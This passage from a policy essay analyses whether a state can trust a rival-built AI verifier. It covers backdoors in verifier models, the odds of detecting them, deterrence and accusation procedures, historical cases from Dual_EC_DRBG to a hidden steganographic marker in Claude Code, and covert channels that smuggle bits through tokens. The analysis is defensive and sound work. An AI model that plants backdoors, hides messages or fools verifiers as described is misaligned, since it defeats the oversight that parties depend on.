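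### Auditing the same weights again

B does not have to find the backdoor before the agreement starts. If it keeps a copy of the weights, it can audit them again when it has better tools. Suppose the first audit has a 10 percent chance of finding the backdoor, and a later audit has a 50 percent chance of finding it if the first one missed it. The total chance of detection is

1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55%.

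A therefore has to consider what B may be able to find years from now, as well as what it can find today. A cannot change the copy in B's archive, even if it improves the backdoors in new verifiers. B's auditors can get better at examining that copy even while A stays ahead in AI. However, better auditing tools might never reveal a backdoor with a strong cryptographic guarantee.

Later detection is a weaker deterrent if A can keep what it has already gained. Aumann and Lindell make the same distinction. Under their strongest definition, a cheater who is caught learns nothing, and they compare the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

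The difference is large in this example. If being caught at either audit cancels A's gain, subversion pays only when

0.45*G* > 0.55*C*, or *G* > 1.22*C*.

If A keeps the gain until the second audit and loses only *C* when caught, subversion pays when

0.9*G* > 0.55*C*, or *G* > 0.61*C*.

So A needs only half as large a gain for subversion to be worthwhile.

Detection helps B only while the harm can still be prevented or reversed. Gan shows how the time available for detection can shrink during a pause. In Gan's example, the weaker state is six months behind when the pause begins and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development. Both states keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so a secret project that starts a year later would need only 8.6 months. If the rival takes ten months to detect cheating, it would catch a project started at the beginning of the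 pause in time, but not one started a year later, even though the visible gap has not changed.

If A is the one cheating, it does not have to catch up first, so B may have even less time. Daley observes that detecting a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. If A has already used a secret model to enter B's military networks, finding the backdoor five years later will help B punish A but will not undo the intrusion.

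B could also learn more by rechecking the records later. Scher and Thiergart describe cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to a complete set of information at the outset and reveals parts of it later. A could commit to its logs when the verifier reads them and reveal them once they were no longer sensitive. B could then compare the logs with the old verdicts. If the verifier had called an obvious violation "compliant", B would know the verdict was false even if it could not explain why the verifier made the error. The two states would have to treat a refusal to reveal the logs as a violation. A could still fool B by forging the logs from the start.

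Even an honest A might resist keeping such an archive. Daley warns that a monitored state must consider what its rival could infer from stored data using future AI systems. AI advances that make a later audit more effective may also let B extract more of A's secrets from the weights and logs.

### How a changing gap affects the bargain

If A's lead grows, B's auditors may fall behind with each new verifier. The states could keep using an old verifier for a while, but they would eventually have to replace it, and each replacement gives A another opportunity to plant a backdoor. If each new version independently has a 2 percent chance of containing one, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one of ten versions does.

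If A planted a backdoor in every version, B would have more chances to find one. If B had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each backdoor, it would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one in five versions. A would do better to plant a backdoor only in the version that would be in use during its planned violation. B could make this harder by insisting on a fixed update schedule and refusing any updates that A proposes at short notice.

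A large enough lead may make the arrangement unsuitable. Scher and Thiergart think the mechanisms they describe are unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI. B could ask for a clause that suspends use of A's verifier if A's models pass an agreed level, though A might hide its best models.

Even an honest verifier will not protect B if A can leave the agreement and quickly gain a decisive advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based only on verification would become unstable and dangerous if important states believed sudden defection was plausible.

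A narrower gap would help B audit A's models, but it could make A less willing to trust B. If the weaker state in Gan's example had as much computing power as the stronger one, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The cost of monitoring limits how long the agreement can last. In Gan's main example, both states would pay for enough monitoring until about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

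An expiry date could make B more willing to accept an uncertain verifier, because it limits how long A can exploit a backdoor and lets B leave if A's lead has grown. In Gan's model, a secret advance also cannot overtake a paused rival if the pause ends first.

But deterrence weakens as the agreement's expiry date approaches, because A has less future cooperation to lose. Suppose that A would lose nine times its possible gain if caught at the start of the agreement, but only as much as the gain if caught near the end. The detection rate needed to deter A would rise from 10 to 50 percent. B would therefore want penalties that outlast the agreement, and the right to keep examining the weights after it ends.

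### When B accuses A

Finding a backdoor may not help B if nobody believes B's claim. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, identify this problem in the original theory of covert adversaries. The victim knows the other party cheated but cannot convince anyone else, because the victim could have faked the evidence. They note that this is worse when the cheater is much more powerful than the victim, as when a citizen accuses a large company.

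The proposed solution is a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It also strengthens deterrence, because a cheater loses more if exposed publicly. If private detection would make A lose twice what it could gain by cheating, and public proof would make it lose nine times that gain, then public proof would lower the detection rate needed to deter A from 33 to 10 percent.

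A and B could create something similar by both signing a hash of the weights at the handover. If B later found a trigger, anyone with the weights could enter it and watch the verdict change. The signed hash would prevent A from claiming that B had altered the model and B from substituting a different one.

This would prove that the verifier had a fault, but not that A had put it there. Hughes and colleagues found that models can also misbehave on inputs nobody planted, so A could describe a real backdoor as an accident. B could also search a verifier that A had not tampered with for accidental faults and present one as sabotage, perhaps because B wanted to leave the agreement or extract concessions.

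B may also have good evidence of a backdoor but be unable to show a trigger, because some backdoors can be set off only with a secret signature. Coe and Vaynman note that disclosing evidence of cheating may make future cheating harder for the disclosing state to detect. If B showed how it had found the backdoor, A would learn what to avoid next time.

A might stop cooperating when it sees which question B will ask. Asharov and Orlandi's protocols prevent this by making a party commit to its answers before it knows which answer the other party will check. A could similarly commit to its training records before B chose which parts to inspect. B would still need an agreed rule for what happens if A then refuses to show those parts.

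*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends that states agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies. The procedure would involve increasing levels of disclosure and end by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. Deterrence weakens if A can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every malfunction as a violation. The overview cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

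Coe and Vaynman avoid this difficulty in their model by assuming that monitoring can miss violations but never raises false alarms. B cannot assume this, so it needs different standards of evidence for different responses. The flagged verifier in the earlier example had a 31 percent chance of containing a backdoor. That would justify asking A for a replacement, which an honest A could supply at modest cost, but it would not justify sanctions. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access. If replacement were the only consequence, A would lose almost nothing by trying to plant another backdoor, so B would need to reserve a heavier penalty for a backdoor it could prove.

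## What states did when asked to trust a rival's or stronger partner's code

No state has yet had to accept or refuse an AI verifier, but governments, companies and standards bodies have often had to decide whether to use ciphers, network equipment or software from a more skilled or unfriendly supplier. In most of the six cases below, they decided without knowing whether there was a backdoor.

| Case | Who was ahead | What others could inspect | What they decided | What later came out |
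|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, a US cipher (1977) | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and IBM | The whole cipher, but not the reasons for its design | They adopted it despite suspicions | The unexplained parts made it stronger, but its key was too short |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, a US random number generator (2006) | The NSA | The whole method, but not the origin of two constants | Some companies used it | Leaked documents pointed to a backdoor |
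| Simon and Speck, two US ciphers (2013) | The NSA | Both ciphers in full, with little of the NSA's own analysis at first | An international committee rejected them | No known backdoor |
| Huawei equipment in Britain (from 2010) | Huawei, in building equipment | The source code | Britain allowed it for years, then banned it from 5G | Many careless flaws, but no public proof of a backdoor |
| Claude Code, a US coding tool (2026) | Anthropic | The program on the user's computer, but not the model | A Chinese agency warned users, and Alibaba banned the tool | Anthropic admitted hiding tracking code and removed it |
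| Chinese AI models in the United States (from 2025) | The United States overall | The weights | Many government bodies banned DeepSeek | Weak safeguards and political bias, but no proof of a planted backdoor |

### Two standards shaped by the NSA

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for its unclassified data. The NSA, which both makes and breaks codes, advised IBM and tested the cipher. Critics thought the 56-bit key was too short, and they distrusted the unexplained numbers in eight lookup tables called S-boxes.

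Some critics alleged that the NSA had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to create a "trapdoor" that only the agency could use. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) describes a 1977 workshop at which experts judged DES to be sound but complained that IBM would not share all the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive things learned during testing.

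The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, although the agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the tables. But the full study was classified, so the public had to take the committee's word for this.

Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, finally explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He reported that IBM's team already knew in 1974 about *differential cryptanalysis*, an attack that outside researchers did not publish until around 1990. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. The secret key affects both messages equally, so it cancels out of the difference entering each table. If a table turns one difference into another unusually often, the attacker can use this pattern to work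 out the key.

IBM chose tables in which the attacker's best guess about any one difference is right at most a quarter of the time. If the guess has to hold for 20 tables, and the tables behave independently, the chance of success is at most

(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a trillion.

The published attack on DES therefore needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key, which makes it impractical.

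According to Coppersmith, IBM kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and narrowed the US lead in cryptography. Coppersmith was not neutral, but this matters little because anyone can check the published tables against the criteria.

The critics were right that the 56-bit key was too short. It has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and anyone could estimate how long it would take to try them all. At a 1976 workshop, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

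Dual_EC_DRBG generates the random numbers that software needs to make secret keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2006 with the NSA's help. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of one coordinate of *sQ* and uses *sP* to make its next secret number. The standard did not show how *P* and *Q* had been chosen.

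In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could have picked a number *d* first and set *P* = *dQ*. That person could reconstruct *sQ* from an output and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*.

This reveals the generator's next secret number, which is enough to calculate every later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Nobody else can feasibly calculate *d* from the two points, so Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately adding a backdoor.

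The standard stayed in force for years afterwards, and the security company RSA made the generator the default in one of its toolkits. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Reuters reported that RSA had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that included the default setting, but RSA denied knowingly adding a backdoor. Nobody has published *d*, so there is no direct public proof that the NSA has it.

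Somebody else did exploit the design, in firewalls made by Juniper. In 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in them, and researchers showed that an intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version with a different point. If state A planted a backdoor in a shared verifier, a third state might similarly steal the secret or substitute its own.

### Could outsiders have told the two apart?

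In both cases, the designers published the whole algorithm but left some numbers unexplained, and the NSA was closely involved. Outsiders could not have known from these facts alone that the numbers strengthened DES and weakened Dual_EC_DRBG. IBM truthfully said that its reasons were sensitive, but a dishonest designer could have given the same answer.

By 2007, however, outsiders could see two differences between DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Critics of DES suspected a trapdoor but could not describe one, whereas Shumow and Ferguson explained exactly how a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would work. The designers of Dual_EC_DRBG could also have easily ended the suspicion by deriving the points from a public random procedure, while IBM could not explain the DES tables without revealing a secret technique.

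So outsiders had good reason to avoid the published points, even though they could not prove anyone had misused them. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but products that needed US government certification had to use the published ones.

State B could ask the same two questions about a verifier built by A: whether a backdoor is possible, and what A would lose by removing the doubt. B would learn little from the first, because any large language model could contain a backdoor, so the second is more useful. A would lose very little by letting B supply the random numbers that training starts from, so a refusal would be suspicious. But an honest A might well refuse to reveal its best training methods, just as IBM refused to reveal its design criteria.

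### Simon and Speck

Dual_EC_DRBG affected how other countries treated the NSA's later designs. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national delegations vote on standards.

Delegates could read both ciphers in full, and neither has large unexplained tables like those in DES. But Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from several countries, including US allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Some cited Dual_EC_DRBG as a reason for their concern. Delegates also complained that the NSA had published little of its own security analysis and did not fully answer their technical questions.

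The NSA published more of its reasoning and agreed to drop all but the strongest versions of the ciphers. The ISO committee still stopped work in 2018 on adding the ciphers to its standard for small devices. That year, a different part of ISO included them in standards for radio identification tags. Researchers have published many attacks on weakened versions, but no backdoor is known.

The delegates' decision was reasonable even if both ciphers were sound. They could not rule out that the NSA knew of an attack they did not, as it had with DES. The agency's record made a backdoor more likely, and the delegates lost little by refusing because other ciphers for small devices were available. In the calculation of whether to accept a verifier, this corresponds to a high initial estimate of the probability of a backdoor and a low value for an agreement. A state that refused the only verifier able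 to judge a rival's research would give up much more.

The case also shows that extra explanation may come too late. If the NSA had published its full analysis with the ciphers in 2013, the delegates would still have had to consider the agency's history, but not its reluctance to answer questions.

### What Britain learned from Huawei's source code

Britain began to worry about relying on the Chinese company Huawei, then a leading supplier of telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw the work.

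The centre's auditors could read Huawei's source code, the version of a program that people write and understand, and Britain had some of the world's best security experts. Yet in 2019 the oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment.

One reason was that the auditors could not reliably confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions, and Huawei's compiling process was so complicated that repeating it did not consistently produce the same result. The auditors would therefore have struggled to tell if Huawei had shown them clean code and installed something else.

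The code was also badly written and maintained. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. The board reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but attackers can exploit accidental flaws as effectively as planted ones.

After more than eight years, the centre could find flaws and show that Huawei's engineering was poor, but it could not show that the equipment contained nothing harmful. Brotz describes the same difficulty with treaty equipment, where the hard part is proving that it has no additional functions.

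Britain ended the arrangement because of US sanctions, not because of a discovery at the evaluation centre. In January 2020 it had given Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident about products built from replacement parts. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

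Model weights would avoid one of Huawei's problems, because B can use a hash to check that the weights in use are the ones it audited. But B would face the same problem at an earlier stage, because it cannot easily confirm that the weights A supplied came from the model's training data and training program, which are the nearest thing a model has to source code. Repeating a large training run is expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations usually lead to slightly different weights.

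### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consists of a program on the user's computer and an AI model on a remote server. Thereallo, an independent developer, inspected the program and reported in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026) that it could hide information in an ordinary sentence it sent to the model, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

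The program did this only if the user had redirected its requests to an address other than Anthropic's, as customers of unofficial resellers do. It then made two changes:

- If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.
- It compared the new address with a list of domains, including Chinese companies and resellers, and a list of keywords such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". It then chose one of four nearly identical apostrophes to show which lists matched.

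Two date formats and four apostrophe styles give eight possible sentences, so each request could carry log₂ 8 = 3 hidden bits. A shared verifier that wrote its reports in free text could leak secrets the same way. Rowstron's filter, which allows only four fixed answers, would block this.

Thereallo thought Anthropic probably wanted to catch resellers and competitors that train their own models on its models' answers, a practice called "distillation". Thereallo found the feature a strange choice for a tool that requires so much trust, but not malicious.

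The Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026) reported that the code had been present since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and that the release notes never mentioned it. It had therefore gone unreported for almost three months in a popular program that anyone could inspect. According to another article, 机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026), a developer checked three versions and confirmed the mechanism in a report on GitHub.

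An Anthropic employee responded on 30 June that the feature was "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. Anthropic removed it at the start of July. A week later, Malwarebytes noted in *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) that the company had not published a detailed account of what happened.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba acted first, banning its staff from using Claude Code with effect from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes an internal notice of 2 July that put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software because of "back-door risks".

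Alibaba had other reasons to dislike the tool. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that the company told staff to use its own coding platform, Qoder. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) adds that ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu had competing products that also stood to benefit.

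China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the official warning on 8 July. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that the database called the risk a "severe threat" and said the program could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196.

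Anthropic replied that users in China were not supposed to have the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). Its terms do bar users in China, but the reply did not explain why Anthropic had hidden the code from everyone else.

Whether this was a backdoor depends on the definition. Anthropic deliberately hid behaviour that appeared only in circumstances it could recognise. But the code did less than the warning suggests. It gave Anthropic no control over the user's computer, and the marker revealed only whether the time zone was Chinese and which lists the address matched.

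The database's operators told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. They were thus willing to let people keep using the accused company's software once the offending code was gone. Alibaba banned the tool altogether. A state that caught a rival hiding something in a verifier would also have to choose between demanding a repair and rejecting the supplier.

### Why nobody can read weights the same way

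Thereallo's own computer did not meet the conditions that activated the marker, so testing Claude Code there would have shown only normal behaviour, however long the test lasted. Thereallo found the marker by reading the program, where a short function named the two time zones and showed what happened when one matched. Anthropic had scrambled the lists of domains and keywords, but so simply that Thereallo could decode them.

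If Anthropic had instead trained the model itself to punctuate its answers differently for users who seemed to work at Chinese laboratories, the changes would have been spread across many weights, with no list to decode or function to read. An auditor would have had to fall back on backdoor scanners.

Repairs are also harder to confirm in a model. An auditor can compare two versions of an ordinary program and see that the suspicious lines are gone. If Anthropic retrained a model to remove a behaviour, a huge number of weights might change slightly, and an auditor could not tell from comparing the two versions whether the behaviour was gone or only harder to trigger.

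Claude Code also shows that readable software is not automatically safe. Many developers had the program, but apparently nobody reported the marker until somebody looked in the right place. B would need to assign people to read the ordinary software around a verifier, including the filter on the verdict and the program that prepares the logs, because A might find it easier to hide something there than in the weights.

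### US suspicion of Chinese models

The United States has been at least as wary of Chinese AI. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia soon banned it from state government devices. In April a US House committee warned that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China and altered its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party.

Some of these concerns apply to DeepSeek's app but not to its weights, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek models on their own servers while government bodies banned the app. Running the model on another company's servers stops DeepSeek from collecting data but does not make the model's answers trustworthy. The same is true of a verifier that B runs on its own hardware.

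CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that agents built on the most secure one at the time were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. These findings concern poor security, not a planted backdoor, but a verifier this easy to manipulate would be useless against a dishonest host.

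In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike found behavior closer to a trigger in DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote code with serious security flaws about 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, and about 27 percent of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Other topics that are politically sensitive in China had similar effects.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. The behaviour could be a side effect of training it to follow Chinese political rules. The model's weights were public, but unlike the decoded lists in Claude Code, they could not settle whether the behaviour was deliberate.

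In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes how suspicion then grew on both sides. US officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3. The United States also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that such measures could undermine the AI talks the two governments agreed to start in May 2026.

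Alibaba gave notice of its ban on Claude Code six days before the Chinese database's warning, although Xiao writes that the warning led to the ban. The ban was at least initially the company's decision, but a foreign government might easily have mistaken it for state policy.

The United States distrusts Chinese models even though it is ahead in AI and can examine their weights. So A might also refuse a verifier that B built, despite having the better auditors.

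## Shared audit tools, joint construction and separate verifiers

States that distrust each other's AI can still change who supplies the audit tools, who builds the verifier and whose computer runs it. States A and B could adopt four such measures between themselves. Each makes B, the weaker state, less dependent on A's assurances, but also has some disadvantage for A.

| Measure | Gap it narrows | What A gives up | Main way it fails |
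|---|---|---|---|
| Shared audit tools | B's weaker means of finding backdoors | Part of its lead in auditing | The tools miss A's own backdoor |
| Joint construction | B's ignorance of how A trains models | Training methods and data | Either state plants something in its contribution |
| Separate verifiers | B's dependence on a model from A | Privacy, because B's computer reads A's records | A fools B's verifier the same way every time |
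| A verifier built by B | B's weaker auditing | Control over the model that judges it | A's records outwit a less capable model |

### Who audits the audit tools

A could give B its best scanners and auditing agents, but B would need to know whether it could trust their results. If B checked them with another of A's tools, it would have to check that tool too.

This regress stops when B fully understands a tool. Khilar's scanner compares two sets of weights, and B's programmers could read such a program line by line or write their own version. They could not do this with a tool that contains an AI model. The best tool in AuditBench used a second model to write texts for the suspect model to continue. If A supplied that second model, a backdoor could make it avoid the texts that would expose the suspect model. B could use its own model instead, but would lose some of the benefit of A's lead.

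B could also test A's scanner on models that B had backdoored. This would measure the scanner's general quality but would probably miss a deliberate blind spot. If the scanner ignored one trigger in a million and B tried 1,000 triggers, B would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding the blind spot. A might not need to tamper with the scanner, because it could hand over an unaltered one after making sure that the scanner missed A's own backdoor.

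*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* proposes that states address "verification backdoors" in joint tools by building them publicly as open-source software and paying large rewards to people who find flaws.

Letting outsiders inspect ordinary software and published standards has worked fairly well. Outsiders explained the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG about a year after NIST published it, and a developer found the hidden marker in Claude Code after almost three months. But a reward for reporting a backdoor may not be enough if a state would pay the finder more to keep quiet. And if only a secret signature can trigger the backdoor, the finder may be unable to demonstrate it.

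The tools are also better suited to publication than the verifier, because any host could practise against the verifier if the states published its weights. The experiment by Haselhorst and colleagues suggests that B should keep its test prompts private even if the tools are public.

A has reasons to hesitate about sharing its audit tools. *In Which Areas* warns that a leading state may avoid joint safety research because the results could help its rival catch up. B may also be able to use interpretability tools that expose backdoors to improve its own models. B would also learn what A can detect, which would help B hide backdoors from A.

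According to the paper, research on verification is easier for rivals to share than joint evaluations of AI systems. Verification mostly confirms claims that a state has already made, while evaluations uncover new information about a system. A search for an unknown backdoor is closer to an evaluation, so it is probably harder to share.

A leading state has shared protective technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A short program that compares model weights might be equally safe to share, but an auditing agent built on A's best model would not be.

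### Common sensors under the Open Skies Treaty

A could limit what it gives away by agreeing with the other state on one standard set of tools for both. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) took this approach to aerial observation. Its members, which included the United States, Russia and many smaller European states, flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory.

The treaty allowed four types of sensor and limited how much detail each could show. Still and video cameras could at best distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres. Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members. Any two members could fly equal numbers of missions over each other. The observed state could inspect the visiting aircraft before the flight or supply its own aircraft, which normally had to carry the best sensors the treaty allowed.

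These rules suited unequal partners because the United States did not have to share its most advanced cameras, and states without spy satellites could use the same equipment as states that had them.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, a joint commission had to approve new sensors, and members argued about upgrades. When Russia asked in 2016 to put digital sensors on one of its aircraft, some critics argued that it would gain more precise intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) reports this objection but judges that switching from film to digital added no real capability, and notes that the treaty's 30-centimetre resolution limit was coarser than the 25-centimetre satellite images already on sale. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, after disputes mainly about restrictions on flights.

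A and B could agree on a list of audit tools in the same way, but a limit on quality works better for cameras than for audit tools. A can design a backdoor that the agreed tools will narrowly miss, whereas it cannot shrink its tanks to escape a camera. If new tools needed both states' approval, A could also veto the one that would find its backdoor. B would therefore also need the right to run private tools on the weights.

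### What Britain and Norway built together

Britain and Norway have tried joint construction despite very unequal knowledge. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway make them. In 2007 they began to design an information barrier together.

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the resulting device, which measured gamma radiation from a sealed container. It showed a green light if it detected the declared material and a red light if it did not, then deleted the measurements.

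The partners agreed on a single design, and each built a prototype at home from ordinary commercial parts. They divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module, and the inspector could then examine it thoroughly. Afterwards, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

By 2015 the device could check whether plutonium was weapons grade by comparing the ratio of two isotopes with an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team wrote two versions of the software to find out which was easier to authenticate. One was in a high-level programming language and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's instructions.

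Britain gave up very little, because the partners never discussed or used information that could help Norway build a weapon. They didn't need that information to specify what the device should do.

But the project never faced a host that was really trying to cheat. In a 2009 exercise, the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that nobody authenticated it. In a 2010 exercise, the inspectors learned so little about the building that they questioned whether the host could "spoof" the measurement. In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom still described the barrier as a research tool and expected it to be hard to use in practice.

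### Building a model together

Norwegian engineers could understand the whole information barrier, but nobody understands a large AI model that well, so A and B would have to control the training process instead. They could agree on the program and data, train the model in a data centre that both guard, and save copies of it along the way so that either state could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training.

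B would then know much more about where the model came from. A would have to reveal its training methods, so it would probably offer older ones.

Neither state should choose the random numbers used in training, because they can hide a backdoor. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a "coin-flip" protocol for protecting network traffic that A and B could also use here. Each state chooses a string of random bits and commits to it, for example by sending the other a hash. Both then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If A chose 0110 and B chose 1100, the result would be

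1010.

The result is random if at least one state chose its bits at random. A state that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its string, but the other state would notice.

Training data are harder to protect. In joint construction, either state could hide examples that create a backdoor in the model among billions of harmless documents, and the training would still follow the agreed procedure exactly. A's auditors are more likely to find a backdoor planted by B than B's auditors are to find one planted by A. The "evaluations bot" that Scher and Thiergart describe would have the same problem, since the states would build it jointly.

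### A separate verifier for each state

If B cannot trust a common model, each state could use its own. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a way to do this in the working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, but nobody has built the full system.

The design does not require any chip that both states trust. Each state has its own trusted computing base and relies only on chips that it made and assembled at home. The process has six steps:

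1. Devices on the data centre's cables compute hashes of the data going in and out. Both states receive the hashes, but only the host keeps the data.
2. The inspector later chooses some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed room inside the host's facility.
3. The host gives the matching data to every computer in the room. One belongs to the host, one to the inspector and, in Cankaya's recommended version, one to a third party.
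4. Each computer checks that the data match the hashes and repeats the AI computation that supposedly took place.
5. Each computer judges whether the work was allowed, perhaps using an AI model.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves the room through a link that both states can watch.

Both states have to trust some simple optical parts, such as a splitter that copies a signal to two places. Engineers can make a splitter by fusing glass fibres together, and either state can check it under a microscope.

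Under the agreement on hacking models, B's own model would read A's logs. A backdoor in A's model could no longer produce a false "compliant" verdict on its own, because B's model would also have to return "compliant".

B could take part even if it could not make advanced chips. It could use its own small, simple device to send heavy calculations to faster chips that it does not trust. The device would not send those chips the result the host had claimed, so a rigged chip could not simply copy it.

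This protects B when the result is a long list of numbers. It does not work for a one-word verdict, because a rigged chip can always output "compliant". B's device would also have to check some of the calculations behind the verdict.

In return, A must let a rival's computer read its secrets. Cankaya warns that leaking even fewer than ten bits from the sealed room could matter. The room could be as small as three server racks, so A could guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

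The evidence may also be incomplete. Repeated AI computations do not always match exactly, partly because chips round numbers differently. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could exploit this to hide about 0.1 bits in each token its models produce. In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel could carry

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

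That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and making the computations exactly repeatable could largely prevent it. But checking known data centres will not reveal work in a secret one. In replies to readers of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya calls secret data centres an important problem that the design does not address.

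### When the verifiers disagree

Under this design, a host that cannot supply data matching a hash fails the check. If a repeated computation gives a different output, the states investigate, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. If the computers reach different verdicts, no result leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

If A has broken the agreement, it can always make the two verdicts disagree by having its own computer answer "compliant". But the verdicts will also disagree if A is innocent and B's computer makes a mistake, or if B deliberately makes it give a false verdict. Separate verifiers therefore protect B from a false "compliant" only by creating a dispute that the two states must settle. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* does not specify how they should do so.

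Honest disagreements would be common if the computers used different AI models to judge the purpose of a project. If B's model wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent records, it would raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 checks. That number would typically vary by about five through chance alone, so one or two real violations would not stand out.

Readers of the draft's online version raised this objection. One argued that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until the inspector learned to dismiss them.

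Disagreements can also leak secrets. B could program its computer to give the wrong verdict whenever it found a certain technique in A's logs, and could then infer from a missing result that A probably uses that technique. Cankaya counts each fault as a leak of one bit and recommends that the states agree on a limit.

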